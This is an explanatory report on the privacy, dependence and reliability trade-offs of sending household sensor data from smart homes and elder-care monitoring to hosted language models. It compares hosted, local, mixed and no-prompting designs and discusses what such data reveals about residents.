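# Sending household sensor data to hosted language models: privacy, dependence and the alternatives

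## How household sensor data reaches a hosted language model

Household sensor data consists of readings from smart home devices, such as motion detectors, door sensors, microphones and cameras, and any text that software derives from those readings. Voice assistants, security systems and services that monitor older or disabled people all use this data. Many of them now send it to a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that takes in text, and often images or sound, and writes a reply.

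The most capable language models need far more computing power than a house contains, so a company runs these hosted models on its own servers and the home reaches them over the internet. With local processing, the model runs on a device, hub or computer inside the home. It is usually a small language model, which has under about 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and can run on consumer hardware. Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output, whether in the home or on a company's servers. A deduction is a conclusion that somebody draws about the residents from their data, such as an illness or a usual bedtime.

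### One night, from bedroom sensor to telephone

Ruth is 83, has early dementia and lives alone in a one-bedroom flat. Her daughter lives two hours away and pays for a monitoring service. Ruth and the service are invented, but the steps below follow published systems, mainly ADL-LLM. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Recognizers for Activities of Daily Living* (Civitarese, Fiori and colleagues, 2024) describes that system in enough detail to copy it.

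At eleven minutes past two Ruth gets out of bed. The sensors report:

```
P01  OFF   02:11:08
M02  ON    02:11:15
M04  ON    02:11:31
M02  OFF   02:11:40
D01  OPEN  02:12:02
M04  OFF   02:12:20
```

A hub in the flat first pairs each ON with its OFF to produce states with a beginning and an end, such as M04 being active for 49 seconds. It then cuts the stream into windows. Ruth's service uses two-minute windows. ADL-LLM used windows of 16 or 60 seconds, depending on the dataset, and each overlapped the next by 80%. Other systems count readings instead of seconds. Shirali, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing*, chose 25 readings per window because fixed-duration windows held very uneven numbers of readings and windows of 50 readings obscured short activities. A counted window would be a poor choice for Ruth because it closes only when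 the 25th reading arrives, which could take hours in a quiet flat at night.

Next, simple rules turn the window into sentences, with the help of a table that an installer has filled in (M04 is the hall, D01 the front door). ADL-LLM writes from the person's point of view, "the subject opened the fridge", on the reasoning that a model has met more sentences of that kind in training than sentences about magnetic sensors. It also prefers "after 8 seconds" to exact clock times, since language models often stumble over arithmetic. A template then adds instructions, the layout of the flat and what the service knows about the resident. This is what leaves Ruth's home:

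> You are an activity recognition system. The flat has a bedroom, bathroom, kitchen and living room, all opening off a hall with the front door. Sensors monitor the bed, front door and fridge, and detect movement in every room. The resident, Ruth, is 83, lives alone and has early-stage dementia. She normally sleeps from 10 p.m. to 6:30 a.m. The possible activities are sleeping, using the bathroom, preparing food, eating, relaxing and leaving home. This 120-second window starts at about 2:11 a.m., with Ruth already in bed. After 8 seconds she gets up and moves around the bedroom. She then spends 49 seconds in the hall, and the front door opens while she is there. At the end of the window the door is still open and no room shows movement. Choose one activity from the list. Reason step by step.

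ADL-LLM's prompt lists rooms, sensed objects and activities, but no biographical information about residents. Households add that information themselves. For example, in the forum thread *Help understanding how to create a prompt for Home-LLM*, a user's prompt for a local model gives the names of the people in the house and the entries that show which of them are at home.

Converting the sensor codes into a paragraph makes the data usable for the model, but it also makes the data readable by people. Anyone who read the paragraph would learn that a woman with dementia has probably just walked out at night and left her door open, which a stranger could hardly tell from the codes.

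Some systems also interpret the readings when converting them to text. In *Layout Agnostic Human Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (2024), a language model wrote the sentences and added the comment "perhaps a sign of an early bird preparing breakfast" to the real reading "M012 ON 06:27:36", before any classification had begun. *Knowledge Distillation for LLM-Based Human Activity Recognition in Homes* (2026) uses a plainer numbered list of events, each with its exact time and a phrase naming the room, the sensor and the event.

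The hub sends the text over the internet with an API key, a secret string that ties the request to a paying account. The model returns a few sentences of reasoning that end in "leaving home", and software extracts that label from the reply. If the model gives a label that isn't on the list, as the one in ADL-LLM did when it answered "preparing midnight snack" for snacking, the software uses the permitted label closest in meaning. An ordinary rule then switches on the hall light and calls the daughter if the label is "leaving home" and the time is between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m.

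### How much text one person produces

A service designed to catch that one event has to send all the uneventful windows too. Shirali and colleagues ran their system on a week of data from Aruba, a test home with a single resident. The week contained 21,622 readings. The system skips temperature readings and groups the rest into windows of 25, which produced 808 windows, or about 115 descriptions of one person's movements a day. That is roughly one every twelve minutes, averaged over day and night.

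Each window took about five calls to a model: one to describe it, one to summarise the five windows before it, two to specialist models that separate easily confused activities, and one for the final decision. Shirali and colleagues estimate roughly 4,000 calls for the week. The final call also included the summary and the last five predicted activities, so a single request could expose much more than a few minutes of someone's life. Most of the models were small ones that might run on home hardware, but the researchers reached them all through OpenRouter, a company that relays requests to other companies' models.

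Overlap increases the number of windows sent to the model. With 60-second windows and 80% overlap, a new window starts every 12 seconds, so the system sends 7,200 a day if it includes empty ones.

Cost has held back the practice of sending every state change in a house to a hosted language model. *AI agents for the smart home* (2024), from the developers of the open-source home-control software Home Assistant, describes the idea of giving a model all of these changes, such as a front door opening at night while everyone is in. The idea grew out of talks with engineers at the chipmaker NVIDIA, who argued for local models partly because users then don't have to worry about a cloud bill in the thousands of dollars. *Knowledge Graph-Guided Temporal Behavior Interpretation with a Local LLM Agent* (2026) reports on a local model that interpreted 48 days of data from a home in windows of one to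 seven days.

### Why language models displaced trained classifiers

Activity recognition, which means labelling stretches of sensor data with what a person was doing, such as sleeping or cooking, long predates the language models now used for it. The usual method was to train a classifier on examples from the home in question. Somebody had to record what the resident was doing, hour by hour, so that the classifier could match readings to activities. Civitarese and colleagues describe this collection as privacy-intrusive, costly and prohibitive. A classifier trained in one home also could not be reused in another with a different sensor layout. If it had learned that "M04, then D01" meant going out, that pattern would be useless in a flat where M04 was above the cooker. Engineers could write rules by hand instead, but this required experts, and the rules handled uncertainty poorly.

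A language model avoids both problems. It has learned from its training text that people cook near stoves and that front doors lead outside, so it can label activities zero-shot, meaning without labelled examples from that home or task. "She is in the hall" also means the same thing in every flat, so only the installer's table changes from one home to the next. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (2025) cites six papers that recognised daily activities in smart homes this way.

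Shirali and colleagues acknowledge, however, that trained classifiers still score higher on the Aruba data, and they do not propose replacing these classifiers where labels and a stable set of sensors exist. They also used labelled readings to choose their own system's window size and define its specialists.

*Thou Shalt Not Prompt* (2025) raises the more basic objection that zero-shot systems rely entirely on a language model, "a service outside of the smart home ecosystem". Its alternative still turns sensor data into text and activity names into text descriptions, but it doesn't prompt a language model for the answer. If that works, portability is a reason to write sensor data as sentences, but a much weaker reason to send those sentences to somebody else's server.

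### Who handles the data

Ruth is the resident. The nurse and the neighbour who call on her are visitors, and they set off the same sensors without having agreed to anything. Ruth's daughter is the caregiver, who reads the results and in this case signed the contract. The device maker sold her the sensors and the service. It rents servers from a cloud host to store and process data, and a model provider runs the language model.

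One company can fill several of these roles. Google makes Nest cameras and runs Gemini, the model that describes their footage. A small device maker is more likely to rent servers from one company and buy access to a model from another. Ruth's paragraph then passes through three companies, or four with a relay such as OpenRouter, and her daughter has accepted terms from one of them.

Even specialists can easily overlook the second arrangement. Civitarese and colleagues assume that ADL-LLM runs on a trusted platform, such as a telemedicine service, but their prototype sent its text to gpt-3.5-turbo, a model that OpenAI hosts. This did no harm because the data came from public research datasets. However, a family that trusted the telemedicine service would in practice have been trusting OpenAI too.

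Google offers its Gemini camera features to outside developers, so another company's app can use Google's model. A household can also assemble its own system and buy model access directly. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025) treats this as the typical cloud set-up, in which users register for API keys and then send commands and device states to remote servers.

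### Alexa+

Alexa+ is Amazon's voice assistant rebuilt around generative AI. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, an Echo speaker listens on the device for a wake word such as "Alexa". When it detects one, it streams a recording, which begins a fraction of a second before the word, to Amazon's cloud, where Amazon transcribes it and acts on the request. Follow Up Mode, which lets people continue without repeating the wake word, turns on automatically when a household joins Alexa+. Amazon also receives information from other makers' devices that the household has linked to Alexa. Developers of add-on "skills" do not receive voice recordings.

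A smart speaker sometimes mistakes another sound for its wake word. Amazon calls this a "false wake", and its *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* lists the resulting audio among the recordings that the account holder can review and delete. A recording of a guest who never spoke to the speaker can therefore end up in the account holder's Alexa history.

Alexa+ is one of the services that use models from more than one company. Amazon's Daniel Rausch told TechRadar, in *No, Amazon isn't changing how all Echos process your voice requests*, that models from both Amazon and the AI company Anthropic process the requests. TechRadar does not specify who operates the servers that Anthropic's models run on.

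The same article describes "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", an Alexa setting that Amazon withdrew on 28 March 2025. It was available on three models (the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the third-generation Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15), and owners had to switch it on. The device then turned speech into text itself, sent the transcript to Amazon's cloud and deleted the audio. Amazon therefore received the words of every request both before and after the change, so critics overstated the loss when they objected that Echo owners were losing local processing. Even with the setting on, the device sent audio for calls, messages and announcements, for teaching Alexa a voice, and for the Alexa Guard security feature, according to the notice quoted in *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature*.

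The affected owners lost a setting that kept the sound of their voices, and whatever else the microphone caught, at home. Amazon said that only a very small minority of its English-language customers had used it, according to Washington University in St. Louis. Owners can still choose not to save recordings, but the audio still travels to the cloud, where Amazon deletes it after processing and keeps the transcript for 30 days.

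### Gemini for Home

Google is replacing its older Assistant with Gemini across its home devices. *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands* (Keverenge, 2026) describes recurring trouble with simple commands as a result of the migration. Gemini also has four camera features, which Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* lists as available in 20 countries to subscribers on the more expensive of two plans. Gemini writes a description of each recorded event ("dog barking and digging in garden", where the camera used to report an animal), puts a short version in the notification, summarizes the day each evening, and answers questions about past footage. Subscribers on this plan get 60 days of event video (Google, 2026).

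When the microphone is on, descriptions can mention nine kinds of sound, including footsteps, breaking glass, gunshots and "screaming/crying", but only if something visible has triggered the recording. McNeal (2026) reported in *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant* that since June 2026 the system has also used clothing and other signals to identify people whose faces are hidden.

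The camera thus produces a searchable written record of what happens in the house. One of Google's sample questions is "When did the dog walker come by?" An adult administrator of the home must accept Google's disclosures and choose the cameras, but setup includes no step for the dog walker to consent. Some of Google's recognition works outside the cloud. Google says that Face Match on the Nest Hub Max, a smart display, sends no images to the company.

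### Home Assistant

Home Assistant lets households choose which language model to use. According to its *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025), a built-in assistant without AI tries to handle each request first by default. It can carry out "Turn on the kitchen light" itself, but it passes "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" to whichever model the household has set up.

Home Assistant's code is open, so it is easy to see what the software sends with a speaker's request. In an older version of the code, it adds the time, the date, the room the speaker is in and an overview of the home. The overview gives the name, room and current state of each "entity" (a single sensor, device or function) that the household has exposed. The model provider can therefore learn whether the front door is locked from a question about a dark kitchen, if the household has exposed the lock.

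The list of exposed entities is the main control a household has, and it can be long. One user, in *Programmatically manage exposed entities for Assist/Ollama (WebSocket API)*, counted more than 300 entities exposed by default. According to Home Assistant's *OpenAI* page, using OpenAI requires an API key from an account with a credit card. OpenAI's logs don't store requests by default, and the household can add its location to web searches. Home Assistant's *Ollama* page describes how to keep everything at home by using a server that runs models on a computer in the house. It uses a small model, qwen3:4b-instruct, by default, and the page recommends exposing fewer than 25 entities.

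Pictures can be sent the same way as text. Home Assistant's published example sends a snapshot from a chicken coop to a model every five minutes, with a request to count the birds. The same template would send out 288 photographs a day if it used a living room camera and a hosted model.

A newer connection works in the opposite direction and exposes more of the home's data. Through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking AI apps to other software, ChatGPT or Claude can query the home directly. Home Assistant tells developers that its built-in voice interface allows no administrative tasks. But its *Model Context Protocol* page describes a second set of tools that can read all entities, logs and history, including anything the household never exposed to its voice assistant. The main connection offers both sets by default and requires an administrator's account. Google has begun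 early-access tests of a similar connection that lets personal agents create and change a household's automations.

### Monitoring older people

A hosted model would receive the most intimate household data in remote care. *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (2026) studies power between older adults and distant relatives who share summaries that a language model has written from sensor data. However, a care system can use a language model without sending it any sensor readings.

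For *Home Health System Deployment Experience for Geriatric Care Remote Monitoring*, Lee, Weakley and colleagues (2026) installed vibration sensors in the homes of two women with dementia, aged 84 and 88, who each lived alone. The sensors plug into wall sockets and pick up footsteps, a running shower or a hand on a medicine bottle. Each produces about 16 gigabytes of data a day, and all of it went to a drive in the home that researchers emptied by hand every week. Only reports on the system's health, such as free disk space, went to the cloud. The team designed a compact trained classifier to recognise activities on a device in the house. They have not yet shown a working monitor, only that the signals of four activities can be told apart in labelled data from a mock apartment.

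The researchers used the language model for a different purpose, to advise the family on where to put the sensors. Placement mattered because the 84-year-old removed all of hers, despite sticky-note reminders not to, and later could not remember doing so. In the second home the researchers installed two sets of five. The woman's son placed one set, and the other followed the model's recommendations, which weighed signal quality against the risk that she would tamper with the sensors. She left the son's sensors alone and disturbed one of the five placed on the model's advice, but the son's positions gave the weakest signals.

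To give that advice, the model needed a description of the furniture, the kitchen appliances and where the medication was kept, and its output included questions for the family about privacy and cognitive decline. If such a tool uses a hosted model, the provider learns that an 88-year-old with dementia lives alone and where she keeps her pills, even though every vibration reading stays in the house.

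## Four views on where the model should run

The people who build and study these systems disagree about whether the paragraph on Ruth should have left her flat. Amazon and Google would run the model in a data centre and protect the data there. The developers of Home Assistant want processing to stay in the house by default, and the researchers behind an assistant called Harmony want it always to stay there. Others would do most of the work at home and send out selected requests, or send the data only to an organisation the resident has reason to trust, such as a telemedicine provider. Sourish Dhekane and Thomas Ploetz, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, think software that only has to label activities should not prompt a language model at all.

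Each case rests on a few premises, and most of them are claims of fact that somebody could check.

### Hosted, with safeguards

1. The most useful features need more computing power than a device in the home has.
2. A large company's cloud is secure, and a professional operator protects data better than a household would.
3. Published commitments, contracts and deletion settings limit what the company does with the data.
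4. So the model should run in the data centre, and customers should control their data through settings.

Amazon cited computing power when it withdrew the "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" setting. Its email to owners, quoted in Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon*, said that the new generative features "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". AWS, Amazon's cloud division, also argues from scale, noting that there are more than 600 million Alexa devices and that Alexa+ passes each request to whichever model suits it best. A household that wanted the same range would have to buy hardware that could handle its hardest request, and that hardware would sit idle for most of the day.

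Google makes a narrower claim in *Private AI Compute* (Yagnik, 2025), which says that advanced AI needs computing power that "at times goes beyond what's possible with on-device processing". The phrase "at times" doesn't specify how much of a home assistant's work needs more power than the device has.

Both companies also learn from pooled data. Amazon says it has to train Alexa on real requests from many kinds of customer so that Alexa can cope with their accents, dialects and noisy rooms. Google combined light and temperature readings from its customers' thermostats, discovered that direct sunlight was making thermostats overestimate the temperature, and wrote a correction. Such improvements help customers, and a company that received no data from homes would find them harder to make. But the thermostat discovery required combined readings from many houses, not a model that reads an account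 of one woman's night.

The claim about security is the least developed of the three. Amazon's Daniel Rausch says in TechRadar's *All your burning Alexa+ questions answered* that Alexa+ is "incredibly secure" and encrypts data in transit. This encryption protects a request from somebody tapping the line, but not from Amazon, which has to read the request to answer it. Amazon and Google describe their own precautions but don't compare them with a household's. They may well be more secure than a family that never updates its router, but an intruder who breaks into a cloud service may get the records of millions of families, rather than the one family whose records are on a home hub.

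Google promises never to sell personal information and to keep video, audio and sensor readings out of ad personalisation. But it admits that its devices regularly send it sensor readings, and that the text of a spoken request to Google Assistant may influence the ads a person sees. Amazon lets owners have their recordings deleted after 3 or 18 months, or save none. It admits that people review what it calls an extremely small sample of interactions, that it may keep records of what Alexa did in response to requests, and that it may go on using systems trained on data customers have since deleted. The deletion settings therefore cover stored copies but not what a model has learned from them. Amazon's record is another reason for doubt, since Popular Science puts the company's 2023 penalties for keeping children's Alexa and Ring interactions for years at around $30 million.

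All of these safeguards are promises about conduct. For some uses, Google has begun to offer a stronger safeguard called attested hardware, which consists of server processors that isolate data from their operator and prove cryptographically which software they run. Yagnik says that data inside Google's version, Private AI Compute, is accessible to no one but the user, "not even Google". Google's technical brief reports that an outside auditor has approved the design and lists deeper independent checks as future work. The two uses that Yagnik names are features of Pixel phones, not of home cameras or speakers.

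### Home only

1. No outside company can keep, sell or hand over data that it never receives.
2. A system that runs in the house still works when the internet connection drops, or when a provider limits its service or closes.
3. Models that fit in a house are good enough for what households need, or soon will be.
4. So the model should run in the house.

Yin, Zhang and Kawahara (2025), in *Harmony*, hold this view in its strict form. Their assistant uses only Llama3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on local hardware. They object that hosted assistants send fine-grained data to third parties, and that a lost connection or a provider's cap on requests can severely reduce the service. They also object that commercial models are often closed, expensive and legally restricted, so outsiders can't inspect them or repeat an experiment, though this matters more to researchers than to residents.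 They report that their assistant performs comparably to those built on GPT-4, a hosted OpenAI model, but concede that the local model is "still unstable in complex scenarios".

Home Assistant's *The Open Home* (2021) stated the principle a year before ChatGPT: "No one else needs to know if you turn on a light bulb". The Open Home Foundation, the non-profit that now supports Home Assistant, has since added reasons that concern AI. Its *Privacy in the smart home* (2025) points out that a smart home combines data from parts of life that would otherwise stay separate, and that AI can now draw powerful conclusions from the combination. Some of those conclusions will be wrong, and the foundation worries that people classed as uninsurable by a company or undesirable by an employer will have no way to investigate the error or reverse its effects. Better deletion settings would do little for them,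 because the harm comes from the deduction rather than the recording.

Courts can also obtain data from a company. Popular Science notes that Alexa recordings have served as evidence in criminal trials, and Google says its privacy commitments for the home do not affect when it may store or share information for legal reasons. Police can search a house too, but the residents will usually know about it.

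The foundation's position is much less strict than Harmony's. It accepts functions that send data out of the home if they offer convenience or security, or if they are not yet feasible locally, as long as the household has switched them on and can switch each one off. Convenience is such a wide exception that almost everything Amazon sells would qualify if the household had asked for it. The foundation and Amazon therefore disagree mainly about the default. An Echo sends its owner's requests to the cloud unless the owner presses the button that cuts power to the microphones.

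They also disagree about what a company may ask for in return. The foundation says vendors should not arbitrarily withhold functions from customers who refuse access to their data. Amazon disables voice ID, which tells Alexa who is speaking, for owners who choose to save no recordings. Whether that is arbitrary depends on whether an Echo could recognise voices by itself. That ability is plausible, because Google's smart display recognises faces on the device after the owner sends Google a set of photographs during setup.

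Paulus Schoutsen, who founded Home Assistant and is president of the foundation, expects the future of AI in the home to be local. But in *AI is optional, privacy isn't*, he grants that "Cloud models have their advantages" and says the project won't shun any model its users want.

Running the model at home does not guarantee that the data stays there. The Open Home Foundation says that control over one's data greatly strengthens privacy "but does not ensure" it, and gives the example of a baby monitor that a family has blocked from the internet. Another maker's device on the same home network may still be able to find the monitor and access its video. A family with a local model could therefore still have a privacy problem caused by the other devices in its home.

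### Mixed

1. Hosted models handle difficult requests better than models that fit in a house.
2. Household requests and device states reveal too much to send out as a matter of course.
3. A local model can handle most requests, particularly once it has learned the residents' preferences.
4. So the local model should go first, and only selected or protected requests should leave.

Xinyu Huang, Leming Shen and colleagues describe a home assistant called HomeLLaMA in *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models*. They built it to address what they call a "performance-privacy dilemma". A small model in the home drafts a plan for the lights, heating and other devices. If the user rejects the plan, the system asks permission to consult a hosted model. If the user agrees, the system strips personal details from the request and sends it mixed with invented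 ones. The user's profile and the list of devices stay at home.

Huang and colleagues disguise requests because bare commands can reveal a lot. In one of their examples, a user asks for a cool living room and the television at 9 p.m., then for a check on the locks and a comfortable bedroom at 10 p.m. A provider that received both commands could infer that the user watched television for an hour and then went to bed. Huang and colleagues concede that a provider may still work out what a user is doing from disguised requests, since they all arrive through the same account. They also concede that their local model gives worse answers than the best cloud assistants, even after training on examples that GPT-4 wrote.

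HomeLLaMA depends on a person who sees the plan and can reject it. That works for somebody arranging the lights for a party. But Ruth hasn't asked for anything when she walks at 2:11 a.m., and nobody else is awake to notice that the local model has labelled her walk "using the bathroom". A monitoring service would need some other way to decide which windows to send to a better model. It could send those the local model labels with low confidence, but a small model can also give a wrong label with high confidence.

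Civitarese and colleagues propose an arrangement that suits monitoring better. In real use, they would run an open-source model on powerful computers in a "trusted domain", such as the infrastructure of a telemedicine service. Although they used an OpenAI model for their prototype, they call cloud providers "untrusted third parties" and warn that data about daily activities may reveal private habits and health problems. They also worry about the cost of a hosted call for every window. Their second choice is a compressed model on a gateway in the home, because they expected its recognition to be significantly worse. They formed that expectation in 2024 after trying Llama 2, which is now very old.

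Under this proposal, every window of sensor data still leaves Ruth's flat, but it goes to the telemedicine service, which is already responsible for her care, and no model provider sees it. This improves privacy substantially if the service can run its own servers competently, which is a lot to ask of a small one. The proposal doesn't help Ruth when her broadband fails.

Apple sells a mixed design for its own devices, in which some models run on the device and protected servers take on work "more complex than on-device models can handle", according to *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Apple originally ran these servers only in its own data centres, but it is now working with Google and NVIDIA to run some of this work on Google Cloud under the same privacy commitments. If the hardware protection works as Apple says, who owns the data centre should matter much less, though the change may surprise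 users who chose Apple to avoid Google.

### No prompting

1. Recognising an activity means choosing one label from a list that the designers already have.
2. Software can make that choice by comparing the meanings of two texts, which doesn't require a model that writes.
3. Prompting a language model exposes data from the home, makes the system rely on an outside service and gives results that vary between versions.
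4. So activity recognition should not prompt a language model.

Dhekane and Ploetz describe their alternative in *Thou Shalt Not Prompt*. A template summarises a stretch of sensor data by its time and duration, the two main locations and the two sensors that fired most. The designers also write one sentence about each activity, based on the layout of the home. A sentence encoder, a model that processes text but cannot generate it, turns each summary and sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system picks the activity whose sentence has the embedding closest to that of the summary. A summary of Ruth's two minutes would mention the early hours, the hall and the front door, so its embedding should be close to that of a sentence about leaving home. The researchers report results comparable to those of systems that prompt a language model, including ADL-LLM.

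They are thinking of health care in particular. They warn that the whole recognition system could stop working if a network fault or an outage cuts off the hosted model. On consistency, they cite an experiment in which the same prompt produced worse results on newer versions of a model. This is version drift, a change in outputs for the same input because the provider changed the model.

But all three of their objections apply to hosting rather than prompting. If Ruth's hub ran an open model that her daughter never updated, it could prompt that model all night without sending anything to a provider, relying on anybody's servers or having the model change. The remaining objection to prompting is that a model that generates text is more than the job requires. That may be right, and it would matter for a cheap hub with little memory, but it depends entirely on how well comparing embeddings works.

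Dhekane and Ploetz acknowledge the method's limits. Their summaries capture only what the template provides for, and they describe writing better summaries without a language model as an unsolved problem. The method confuses similar activities, such as preparing lunch and preparing dinner. It also needs precise definitions, which are hard to supply for something like "personal hygiene". In Ruth's case, the template has no place for the order of events. The summary would mention the front door but omit that it was still open at the end while no room showed movement, which is what her daughter most needs to know.

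The argument also applies only to labelling activities. Someone who accepts it could still want a hosted model for conversation, or for a request like "It's dark in the kitchen".

### What the four sides agree on

Proponents of all four views accept that the strongest models run in data centres, but they differ over how much that matters in a home. In September 2025 Home Assistant reported that, in one contributor's tests of home control, recent local models on graphics cards with at least 8 gigabytes of memory were "nearly keeping up" with the big cloud models. Other researchers reported a clear gap on some tasks a few months earlier and on others a few months later.

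They also accept, mostly by implication, that some household functions must be more reliable than others. Schoutsen says the foundation's projects will never make a working smart home depend on AI, and that a household wanting only fast voice control doesn't need a language model. Dhekane and Ploetz single out health care as the area where a standstill would do harm. AWS says Alexa needs reliable and resilient infrastructure.

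A household doesn't have to adopt one of the four positions for everything it owns, because an outage matters more for some devices than for others. If a voice command for a lamp fails, the resident notices at once and walks to the switch. But nobody notices that a fall detector has failed until somebody has fallen, and that person may have no other way to call for help. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. That would be a minor nuisance for the lamp, but a monitoring service would at least need to alert the caregiver that it had stopped, and preferably switch to a fallback, a simpler function that takes over when the main one is unavailable. The household could reasonably ask a hosted model for recipes, control its lights with fixed rules and keep the bedroom sensors on a local system.

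All sides also say that people should have a choice about their data, but they are vague about which people. The Open Home Foundation gives ownership of the data to those who pay for a device "or who live in homes where the data is generated". Ruth's daughter pays for the sensors and Ruth lives with them, so both own the data under this definition. The foundation does not explain what should happen if Ruth wants the sensors removed.

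### Five questions of fact

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much convenience people should get in return for letting a stranger know when they go to bed. Answering five questions would reduce much of the disagreement.

1. What does household sensor data reveal? If motion and door readings show little beyond whether somebody is at home, supporters of home-only processing could drop their objection to hosting those readings and concentrate on cameras and microphones. If the readings reveal dementia or a new illness, Amazon and Google would have to offer more than deletion settings, and the case for sending such data only to a health provider would be much stronger.

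2. What do providers do with the data? Proof that they delete it on time, keep staff away from it and don't train on it would remove most of the privacy argument against hosting, although courts could still demand whatever remained. Evidence of long retention or repeated misuse should persuade supporters of hosting that promises are not enough.

3. What stops working when the hosted model fails, changes or disappears? If interruptions are short and fallbacks work, dependence is a tolerable price and the warning about a standstill loses its force. If providers withdraw models at short notice, or a new version quietly labels the same night differently, then monitoring shouldn't rely on a hosted model however well the provider protects the data.

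4. How good are the models that run in the home? If they do as well as hosted models at the tasks a household actually has, Amazon's argument from computing power fails for those tasks and a mixed system has little reason to send anything out. If they miss dangerous events that a hosted model catches, people who insist on local processing would have to accept a greater risk to residents like Ruth. Dhekane and Ploetz face a version of the same test. They would have to reconsider if prompting, even of a local model, proved much better at separating activities that a nurse needs to tell apart.

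5. How much privacy does each technical option deliver? If independent experts can confirm that attested hardware shuts out its operator, a hosted model could be almost as private as a local one, and supporters of home-only processing would have to rest their case mainly on reliability. If a provider can pick out the real request from HomeLLaMA's invented ones, its designers would need better protection or would have to send much less.

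## What can be deduced about residents from sensor data

Some of the paragraph about Ruth is direct content, which needs no interpretation. This includes her age and diagnosis, which the service wrote in, and the opening of the front door, which a sensor recorded. A reader might deduce that she has wandered off in confusion, and somebody who read a year of such paragraphs could deduce more, for example that her dementia was getting worse.

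Researchers have mostly tested household sensors on the simplest deductions, such as labelling a resident's activity as "sleeping" or "leaving home". There has been much less testing of whether those labels can show that a resident is ill, religious or seeing someone new. The closest recent evidence comes from phones, which differ from homes in important ways.

### From the wall socket to the camera

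A smart plug measures how much electricity one appliance draws. ADL-LLM treats the appliance as on when the reading passes a threshold, so the data directly shows only something like "the television was on from 12:34 to 13:02". Concluding that someone was on the sofa takes a small deduction, and concluding that the owner is away or unwell because the kettle has not been used since yesterday takes a larger one.

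Door and motion sensors show where people are and, above all, whether anyone is in. *TRACE* (Shi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) counts the resident as out if the last signal came from a sensor at the entrance and nothing else fires for three minutes. This rule doesn't need a language model, and anyone with the sensor data, including a burglar, could apply it by hand. It would place Ruth outdoors by about 2:15 a.m., but it would do the same if she were standing still in the hall.

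These sensors are much worse at showing what people are doing. In an example from Shi and colleagues, somebody at a dining table may be eating, working or reading. Civitarese and colleagues avoided the best-known public recordings, which consist mainly of motion data, because early trials suggested that a language model could not label them reliably. Motion sensors also can't tell people apart, so both groups worked mainly with one person at a time. Because Ruth lives alone, her activities are easier to deduce than those of a family of five. Encryption doesn't hide all of this. *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (2026) reports that an amateur in the next flat could use wireless traffic to work out residents' routines and when their guests slept.

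Audio contains far more explicit information. A recorded kitchen conversation may mention a diagnosis, a debt or a quarrel, leaving a listener little to deduce. A transcript without the sound is often enough to reveal such details. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites research in which language models inferred sensitive attributes from people's text and images, and warns that removing names and other identifiers can't fully prevent this. A year of transcribed requests to a smart speaker could allow similar inferences, even if the company deletes the audio.

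A camera adds faces, clothes and whatever objects are in view. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, had a model examine ten photos from each participant's phone. It detected a tattoo on one person's shoulder. It also suggested a connection to African American culture based on the name of a product in another picture, an afro pick with a black fist. The participants had not taken the photos to reveal these details. Over months, a camera in a living room could record the post on the table, the books on the shelf and the people who come to dinner.

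### What one minute of readings shows

The scores for ADL-LLM give some idea of which household activities are easiest to recognise. Civitarese and colleagues tested the system on two public datasets. UCI ADL covers two people living in their own homes, one for 14 days and the other for 21, with sensors on beds, couches, cupboards, doors and a few appliances. In MARBLE, 12 people acted out scripted routines among sensors on drawers, seats, a stove and a television, while a phone recorded their calls and a watch recorded which room they were in.

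The model, gpt-3.5-turbo, worked zero-shot. The researchers scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances misses against false alarms. These are its scores in the two real homes:

| Activity | Home A | Home B |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeping | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Leaving home | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Showering | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Personal care | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Relaxing on the couch | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Preparing lunch | 0.91 | 0.40 |
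| Preparing breakfast | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Preparing dinner | not in the data | 0.33 |
| Snacking | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Average, weighted by frequency | 0.94 | 0.75 |

The language model averaged 0.80 on MARBLE. The best of three classifiers trained on 30% of each dataset scored 0.97 in Home A, 0.75 in Home B and 0.82 on MARBLE, so the language model came close without any training on these homes.

The model was best at recognising when people sleep, wash and go out, which many residents would consider more private than when they snack. Home B had fewer kitchen sensors, with no motion sensor over the stove and no plug sensor on the toaster. The model was much worse at identifying lunch there, but still scored 0.90 or better on sleeping, showering and leaving home. The comparison is rough because the two homes had different residents, but it suggests that a household could remove several sensors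 and still reveal when nobody is in.

Taking medicine was harder to detect. The model scored 0.47 for this activity on MARBLE because it recognised it only when the person was at the medicine cabinet. If someone carried the pills to the kitchen table, the sensor data looked as though they were preparing a meal or sitting down to eat.

Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt, known as few-shot prompting, helped a little. The system chose the examples that most resembled the current window. With seven examples, drawn from a pool of 5% of the training data, the average rose to 0.96 in Home A and 0.77 in Home B, and stayed at 0.80 on MARBLE. An installer could collect such examples in an afternoon by asking the resident to make a cup of tea and lie on the bed.

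Changing the model made a larger difference. On MARBLE, the average fell to 0.68 with Llama-2, which the researchers ran on their own server, and rose to 0.84 with OpenAI's gpt-4o. All these models are now old, so the scores are best read as a record of what was possible in 2024.

But the wording of the prompt mattered even more than the model. When the researchers gave gpt-3.5-turbo a much simpler description of the same events, in another group's format, the average fell from 0.80 to 0.47 on MARBLE and from 0.94 to 0.55 in Home A. What an outsider can learn from the readings therefore depends heavily on how skilfully they prepare the data.

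### An attacker with a leaked file and a chatbot

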